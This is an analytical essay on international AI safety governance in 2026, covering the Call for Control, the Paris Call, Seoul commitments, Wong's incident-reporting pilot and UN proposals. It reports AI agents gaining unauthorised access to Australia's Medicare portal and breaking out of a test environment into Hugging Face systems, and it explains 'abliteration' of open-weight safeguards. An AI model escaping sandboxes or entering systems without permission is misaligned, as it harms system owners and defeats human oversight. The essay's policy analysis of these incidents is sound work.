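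Which governments were missing matters more than the exact number of signatories. Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The governments with the most direct authority over the leading American and Chinese developers were therefore not among those making the request. Only five of the institute network's ten members were on the original list: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore.

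The signatories have some power because they can set conditions for selling AI in their markets. Eight are EU member states, and the EU's AI Act already requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Smaller countries acting alone would have less influence, since a company could choose not to sell there.

A week later, the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that, of the two absent powers, the United States saw no need for global controls, while China did not oppose international oversight within the UN. The third demand goes through the UN, so China's absence may have had less to do with the proposal than with who was making it, but the Chinese government's reasons are unclear.

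### The Paris Call, clause by clause

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée, and this time companies signed too. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

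The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists these signatories:

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- **Other organisations:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute for international relations

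The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI and the four other organisations. The declaration remained open, so late signatures could explain the extra countries, but not Sakana AI's absence. Stanciuc still counted six countries and ten companies that evening. Britain would be the most significant addition, because it had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement.

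The Paris Call has three main commitments, and their verbs vary a good deal. The table lists the most important clauses in order, with the evidence that would show a signatory had broken each one.

| Who promises | Verb | Subject | Evidence of a broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | "are committed to establishing" | A common framework for evaluation and risk management | None, without a date |
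| Everyone | "agree to publish" | Non-sensitive findings of evaluations, in a standard format | A signatory runs evaluations and publishes nothing, though it could call the findings sensitive |
| Everyone | "commit to ensure" | Strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | A breach of a national standard, where one exists |
| Governments | "recognize the need" | Laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage | None |
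| Developers | "commit to disclose" | A model's capabilities, limitations and known risks | Proof that a company hid a risk it knew about |
| Developers | "support", where appropriate | Testing by qualified independent evaluators | Hard to establish, because of the qualifications |
| Developers | "commit to implement" | Ways to shut down models within their control | A company cannot stop a model it is training or using |
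| Developers | "acknowledge" | The risk that people remove a model's safeguards | None |
| Everyone | "recognize the value" | Better sharing of information about serious incidents | None |
| Governments | "commit to offer" | Safe channels for whistleblowers | A government has no such channel |

How much the compliance clause adds depends on where a company operates. It repeats existing law in countries with demanding rules, and gives companies nothing to comply with where the authorities have set no standard. The lack of a standard is a particular problem for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, because the US government did not sign and opposes new rules.

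The promise to support independent testing applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This lets companies that already allow outside testing continue as before, and those that do not can argue that refusing is their existing practice. Five of the six countries on the Canadian list had signed the Call for Control, which asked for mandatory testing before release and enough access for evaluators, but the Paris Call contains neither. The most likely explanation is that companies took part in the negotiations, though the published accounts do not show who asked for which change.

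The promise about shutting models down is more substantial because it covers training and internal use, which outsiders seldom see, as well as products on sale. But it requires only that a company be able to stop a model and does not specify when it should. The Seoul commitments partly fill this gap for the five companies that accepted both texts (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI), because they agreed to set thresholds for action. The other five have not promised to set thresholds.

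The words "within their control" also exclude open-weight models that other people have downloaded. The developers only acknowledge the danger of "abliteration" in these models, which means editing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and add that open-weight models benefit research and innovation. This wording lets the developers avoid a difficult argument, since Mistral releases such models and Hugging Face hosts them for thousands of developers.

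The wording of the declaration varies between official versions. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version omits verification. The practical difference is small, because the word appears only in the introduction and no clause sets up a way to verify anything.

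Macron wrote on social media that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models. The declaration is more qualified, saying that evaluation is independent where appropriate and public where the findings are not sensitive.

### How the promises compare

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
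|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, later 20 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Six countries and ten companies on the Canadian list |
| Who must act | The companies that signed | Companies, governments and UN members, whether or not they signed | The governments and companies that signed |
| Testing before release | Companies assess severe risks themselves | Mandatory testing, with independent evaluation | No specific duty |
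| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | A reason for states to meet, with no level proposed | None |
| Deadline | The Paris summit | None | None |
| Follow-up | No body responsible | A possible future institution | National authorities, plus a shared public repository |

Neither of the 2026 texts sets a deadline, so nobody will be able to count failures as METR and the Midas Project did after Seoul. Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline, also signed the Paris Call, and it could go two years without acting on that promise and still not have missed a deadline.

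The Paris Call does improve on Seoul in other ways. Its demands apply to governments as well as companies, and the promise to protect whistleblowers could be valuable because employees are often the first to know when a company breaks its own rules. The signatories also plan a public repository of evaluation results, which might include methods for attacking models to find their weaknesses. It would let a small country compare models without testing each one itself, but the text does not specify who will run the repository.

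### Whether a weak text was worth signing

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, considers the Paris Call too weak to enforce. The Paris Call falls clearly short of the standard set by the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which CeSIA had helped organise. It sets no shared risk limit, so two companies could find the same dangerous ability in their models and respond differently without either breaking a promise. It also creates no penalty and names no one to check whether signatories keep their commitments.

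The first argument for such a text is that American companies were willing to sign it. The US government would not support mandatory testing, so a direct promise from these companies was one of the few things other governments could hope to get from them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have now publicly promised to disclose known risks and keep the ability to shut their models down. Employees, journalists and investors can quote the promise if a company breaks it, and legislators can later make it a requirement, which the companies would find awkward to oppose.

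A stricter text might also have had fewer signatories. Google and Meta did not accept even this one, though they may have had reasons unrelated to its strictness. Some critics of weak commitments evidently thought it worth supporting. The organisations behind it include Bengio's LawZero and SaferAI, whose founder, Siméon Campos, criticised the Paris summit. Nicolas Miailhe, who had written about companies moving their own thresholds, supported it on behalf of AI Safety Connect.

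Many companies failed to keep the promise they made in Seoul even though it had a deadline, which weakens this defence. A looser text is likely to change less. CeSIA's criticism of the current declaration is therefore right, but two modest additions would answer much of it without asking companies to accept a common threshold. The signatories could set a date for the first standardised publication of their evaluation findings and name an organisation to run the repository. Outsiders could then at least see who had contributed.

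Some governments planned to continue the work. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Three days after the Élysée meeting, Britain and Norway agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to work together more closely on subjects including AI security and international governance. A G20 agreement would be more ambitious than either autumn declaration, and less likely, because it would have to include the United States and China.

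### What prompted the autumn declarations

Støre provides the clearest evidence about cause. In an interview published five days before the Call for Control, he said he found it very thought-provoking that the heads of the three largest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own businesses. He added that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) names Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk among those who had spoken out. Støre said these warnings were why he was in close contact with colleagues abroad.

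Company staff had made even more alarming statements. The week before, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow down. Støre's explanation of his motives is probably more reliable than such explanations from politicians often are, because he gave it before there was a declaration to justify.

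The Call for Control gives the same reasons. It cites warnings from "leading scientists and executives" and AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It does not name the systems or the companies. The Paris Call mentions no recent incident or warning, though Macron told the public that the risks had already become visible.

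Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Støre then texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, the French islands off Newfoundland, while France pressed the UN Security Council to take up AI and security.

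Leaders and their aides also described the United States as reluctant to deal with the risks. Støre said he heard the American president say that only beating China mattered. The warnings explain the timing of the autumn declarations, and American reluctance helps to explain why countries with few leading developers took the initiative. There is much less evidence that the omissions of the Paris summit, 19 months earlier, prompted the declarations. Neither text mentions those omissions, and neither did Støre in the interview.

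The Paris Call does list the efforts it builds on:

- the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries drew up guidance for AI developers in 2023
- the Seoul commitments
- a G7 meeting on AI at Evian
- the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026
- the Call for Control

The list leaves out the summits at Bletchley Park and New Delhi, as well as the one Macron had hosted in Paris. Leaving out Paris suggests that even the French government did not see that summit as a foundation for work on frontier safety.

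Neither declaration mentions the Singapore Consensus. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the Call for Control, but the omission there proves little because the text is very short and mentions no earlier effort. The omission from the Paris Call is more informative, since that text credits others by name. The drafters may have wanted to list only political meetings and formal commitments, which would also explain why they did not mention the International AI Safety Report. They probably knew about the Consensus, because Bengio and Miailhe, whose organisations supported the Paris Call, had both worked on it.

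The Paris Call and the 2026 edition of the Consensus both cover cyber misuse, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and the removal of safeguards from open-weight models. But ministers at Seoul in 2024 had already raised concerns about weapons and about models that evade human oversight, so these concerns could have come from many places. The Consensus may have helped make such ideas familiar to officials, though the two texts provide no evidence that it did more than that.

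The institute network is in a stronger position, because the Paris Call names it in the first commitment and recognises that it can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare. The network had spent two years practising this work, and if it had collapsed after the Paris summit, the drafters would have had no comparable group to turn to. However, the mention gives the network no money, task or deadline. The United States, one of its most influential members, did not sign, and might object if the other members asked the network to carry out the declaration. The members also still have to agree on what a standard evaluation report should look like, which they had left open in February 2026, before the network can supply the standard format that the Paris Call promises.

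## Reporting incidents and building a permanent body

The Call for Control and the Paris Call both support sharing reports of serious AI incidents, but neither names an office to receive them. Someone other than the leaders who sign a declaration has to read each report, ask for missing details, compare it with earlier cases and warn others at risk. In Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, an account of a conference session, the Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo similarly said that regulations stay on paper without dedicated agencies to enforce standards.

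In autumn 2026, Singapore's leaders proposed two ways to fill this gap. One was a trial of shared incident reporting, which a few countries could start within months. The other was a permanent international institution, which would take much longer.

### The reporting pilot

Norway and Finland hosted a virtual meeting of leaders on frontier AI safety on 28 October 2026, five weeks after launching the Call for Control. It involved 22 countries and the European Commission, according to AsiaOne. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told the meeting that what people know about the safety of frontier models comes from the developers, although governments and businesses also see failures when they use these models. Many such failures do no harm and may fall outside existing reporting rules, but others could still learn from them.

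Wong suggested that interested countries start by agreeing on incident categories and what information to share about each incident. They would then explore how to collect and exchange reports securely. If the trial worked, they could consider a wider framework. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that participation would be voluntary and that any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial concerns.

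The rest of the pilot depends on agreement about categories. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system, one country might record a cyberattack, another a loss of control and a third a software fault. Nobody could then tell from the combined reports whether such break-ins were becoming more common.

Companies already disclose some incidents themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing unintended behaviour by its models, and published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. That is useful, but the company decides what to include. At a closed-door meeting during a cybersecurity conference in Singapore that October, governments asked OpenAI and Anthropic for greater transparency and faster reporting when people use AI in cyberattacks (Ng, 2026, *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster*).

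### What aviation does with near misses

Wong used international aviation as his model. His digital minister, Josephine Teo, had also recommended aviation-style safeguards in September, according to CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026).

The country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was built and registered and where its airline is based can take part. Under international rules, the investigation is meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

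Plane crashes are too rare to reveal every weakness in the aviation system. Near misses, such as two aircraft passing too close together, are much more common and often have the same causes. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

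This protection would be harder to copy for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but only a few companies make frontier models, so a report might identify the developer even with the name removed. A company that reports every failure may also look more dangerous than a competitor that doesn't. Wong's published proposal has no equivalent of the waiver. Without one, the pilot program will probably get more information from users, who have less to lose, than from developers.

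Aviation also has regulators who can ground an aircraft until its manufacturer fixes a fault. The pilot project would give its members information, and each government would have to decide what to do with it under its own laws.

### An intruder in an Australian health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Lee mentions this case alongside another in which an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Medicare case is a good test of Wong's proposal because it crossed a border, with an American company's agent accessing an Australian government system.

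Neither the company nor the government would know everything about an incident. The table shows what another country would want to know, who could best answer, and why they might hesitate.

| What others need to know | Who could report it | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reached, and whether it copied or changed anything | The Australian agency responsible for the portal | Other government sites may have the same weakness |
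| How anyone noticed the intrusion | The agency, the country's cybersecurity service or OpenAI | Future intruders could learn to avoid detection |
| What task the agent had, and who gave it | OpenAI | The task may involve a customer's business or a secret test |
| Why the safeguards failed | OpenAI | The answer may reveal trade secrets or help people get around the safeguards |
| Whether the agent entered other systems | OpenAI, from its records | The company could face lawsuits |

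Wong's proposal does not create a central office, so Australia would presumably collect the reports at home and pass them to the other participating governments. Australia signed the Call for Control and could easily join. The United States, where OpenAI is based, did not sign, so the company would report voluntarily unless a country where it operates required reports by law. OpenAI did sign the Paris Call, but on incident reporting its signatories only recognise the value of better information sharing.

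The case also shows a gap in a scheme built around users. Wong spoke of governments that come across failures "as users", but Australia was the agent's target and need not have been OpenAI's customer. The categories would have to cover people and organisations harmed by AI systems they never chose to use.

Some secrecy concerns can be handled by delaying or leaving out details. Australia could quickly send a short notice with the date, the type of system and the kind of access the agent gained, and withhold the technical details until its engineers had fixed the weakness. Other governments could check their own portals in the meantime. OpenAI could describe the agent's task in general terms without naming a customer. Explaining why the safeguards failed is riskier, because the details that would help another developer would also help an attacker. A few trusted specialists could see that explanation,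 perhaps at the safety institutes, which already handle sensitive tests.

If the portal had blocked the agent, nobody would have been harmed, and officials might have recorded one more failed login among thousands. But the agent would still have tried to enter a system it had no permission to use, and reporting the attempt could have warned every other government with a similar site. To recognise such a near miss, officials need to know that the visitor was an AI agent and whose it was, which is why the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents calls for traceable identities.

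Many countries would struggle to take part. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. If reports came mainly from high-income countries, low-income countries might look safe only because few people there could detect incidents.

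### What a framework convention is

A framework convention is a binding treaty in which governments agree on general aims, set up institutions and leave most specific duties to later agreements. A detailed treaty, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, includes specific duties from the start.

The best-known example is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Governments adopted it in 1992 and committed to preventing dangerous human interference with the climate, but did not define how much warming would be dangerous. They agreed to report their emissions, and they created a secretariat and a regular conference. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts for industrialised countries, but it took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. No climate treaty stated a temperature limit until 2015.

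Applied to AI, this approach would let governments agree that they want to prevent a loss of control without first settling on a risk threshold, which they have failed to do since Seoul. As with emissions, an early duty could be reporting, which could start from the categories in Wong's pilot. But governments took 23 years to put a number on "dangerous" in a climate treaty, and global emissions rose in the meantime. That pace may be too slow for AI, since developers release new frontier models every few months.

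Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked governments at the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 to "explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. The headline of Garekar (2026), *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, is a little stronger than his request. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause in development, since "the genie is already out of the bottle", and that new rules and institutions would help more. He worried about loss of control, rogue actors using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic disruption. The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework at the same assembly.

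### Telephones and reactors

Balakrishnan said the world might also need an institution to set common technical standards for AI. He gave as examples the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates global telecommunications, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear safety and civilian uses of nuclear power.

These agencies have very different powers. ITU standards help networks in different countries connect, so companies have a commercial reason to follow them, because a phone that cannot reach foreign networks is hard to sell. But if an AI company skips a safety test, its model works just as well for most customers and may reach the market sooner, so an AI agency based on the ITU would need governments to make its standards compulsory.

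The IAEA also publishes safety standards, but it is better known for its inspectors, who check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but anyone who has an AI model's parameters can copy them in a few hours, and an inspector who finds one copy cannot know how many others exist. The large clusters of chips that companies use to train models are easier to find, though methods for verifying how the chips are used are still immature.

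As Garekar quotes him, Balakrishnan cited both agencies for their work on standards and did not ask for inspectors. Wong went further on 12 October, calling for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). Such audits would require access to companies' models, and therefore the consent of the companies' home governments.

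### The panel and the Dialogue

The UN already has two permanent forums on AI. According to the United Nations, their mandate comes from the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in 2024. In the UN Sustainable Development Group's *Great Power, Greater Responsibility*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described the Compact as the first universal agreement on the governance of AI.

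The first forum is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. It aims to give all governments the same evidence. In June 2026 the panel warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI acting by itself or from people misusing it, as quoted in *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). A further brief in November covered countries' capacity to use and test AI. The panel found that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, and recommended that countries test them in their own languages. The safety institutes had reached a similar conclusion through their joint testing exercises.

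The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do about the evidence. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In his opening remarks, Guterres complained that whole societies were being experimented on "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). According to GDN Online, the organisers did not intend to produce a treaty.

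The Dialogue's main achievement so far is broad attendance. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That is hard to reconcile with the Paris summit, which drew people from more than 100 countries, unless he was counting only governments that formally took part. Still, the Dialogue is open to every government, while the institute network has ten members and the Paris Call began with six countries.

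### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes Guterres as asking governments there to develop an AI risk management framework "backed by independent and credible oversight", and to do so "within the next year". But allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which reprints a UN News article, quotes him as asking them to "begin discussions" on one, which they could do by holding a meeting.

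The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. It would also help countries that could not otherwise put these into practice. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and that the companies building them must be accountable, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

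This is not the framework convention that Balakrishnan mentioned, despite the similar name. Three days before the summit, Gill said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. That makes it easier to accept, but the promised oversight has no obvious legal basis, and without a treaty an overseer can examine only what companies and governments choose to show it.

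A one-year deadline is tight but not absurd for a general text. Governments negotiated the climate convention, a binding treaty, in about 15 months. A more serious difficulty is that Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. In late November governments had not yet chosen his successor, who may have other priorities. Guterres said he would advise the next Secretary-General that controlling AI properly was necessary for humanity "to maintain control of our world".

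### Starting small or waiting for everyone

Wong told the October meeting that smaller groups of interested countries from different regions should take the lead on particular tasks and build on work already under way. The argument for this is that such groups can move faster because they don't have to wait for the most reluctant government. For example, the Call for Control grew from 20 countries at its launch to 32 by 20 November, by Gill's count, and the Paris Call grew from six to 17.

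Those who prefer the UN argue that a small group lacks the right to make rules for everyone else. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. The UN may also be better at getting both the United States and China to take part in talks. Before the summit, its organisers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend, although neither country had signed the Call for Control at its launch or the Paris Call.

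However, a country that attends may still not consent. The AFP article in The Express Tribune describes international regulation as little more than "a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. The American government has favoured a voluntary code of conduct, which a group of technology executives accepted at a meeting with Donald Trump in September. If a universal body needed American agreement to every rule, it might produce very few rules.

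Incident reporting can start with a few countries, because five that exchange reports will learn something even if a sixth stays away. An auditing body would need at least the United States and China as members, because otherwise competitors could sell whatever it held back. It would make sense to begin the reporting pilot now with whichever countries are willing, and to negotiate over the auditing body at the UN. The pilot's members should include some poorer countries from the start, or its categories will reflect only the incidents that rich countries notice.

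Small groups of countries may also have some influence over companies as customers. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, Mottley said it should be a condition of sale. Emmanuel Macron told the summit by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. A developer could do without Barbados as a customer, but would find it much harder to give up 30 countries that had adopted the same condition.

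### What exists so far

By early December 2026, the scientific panel was publishing its work and the Global Dialogue had met once. The framework convention had only been suggested in a speech, and the reporting pilot was still a proposal. Finland and Norway announced after the October meeting that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted Wong's plan.

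The organisers in Bridgetown had not planned a negotiated outcome. The summit issued a call to action that urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and Guterres has proposed a global fund to build countries' capacity. None of these appeals commits anyone to provide money, and the money would pay for using and testing AI rather than for an international watchdog.

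Norway has the most definite plans for the coming year. In 2027 it will chair digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries and make frontier AI safety its main focus, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The group is small and mostly rich, but its members already work together and could try out a common incident form without waiting for the UN.
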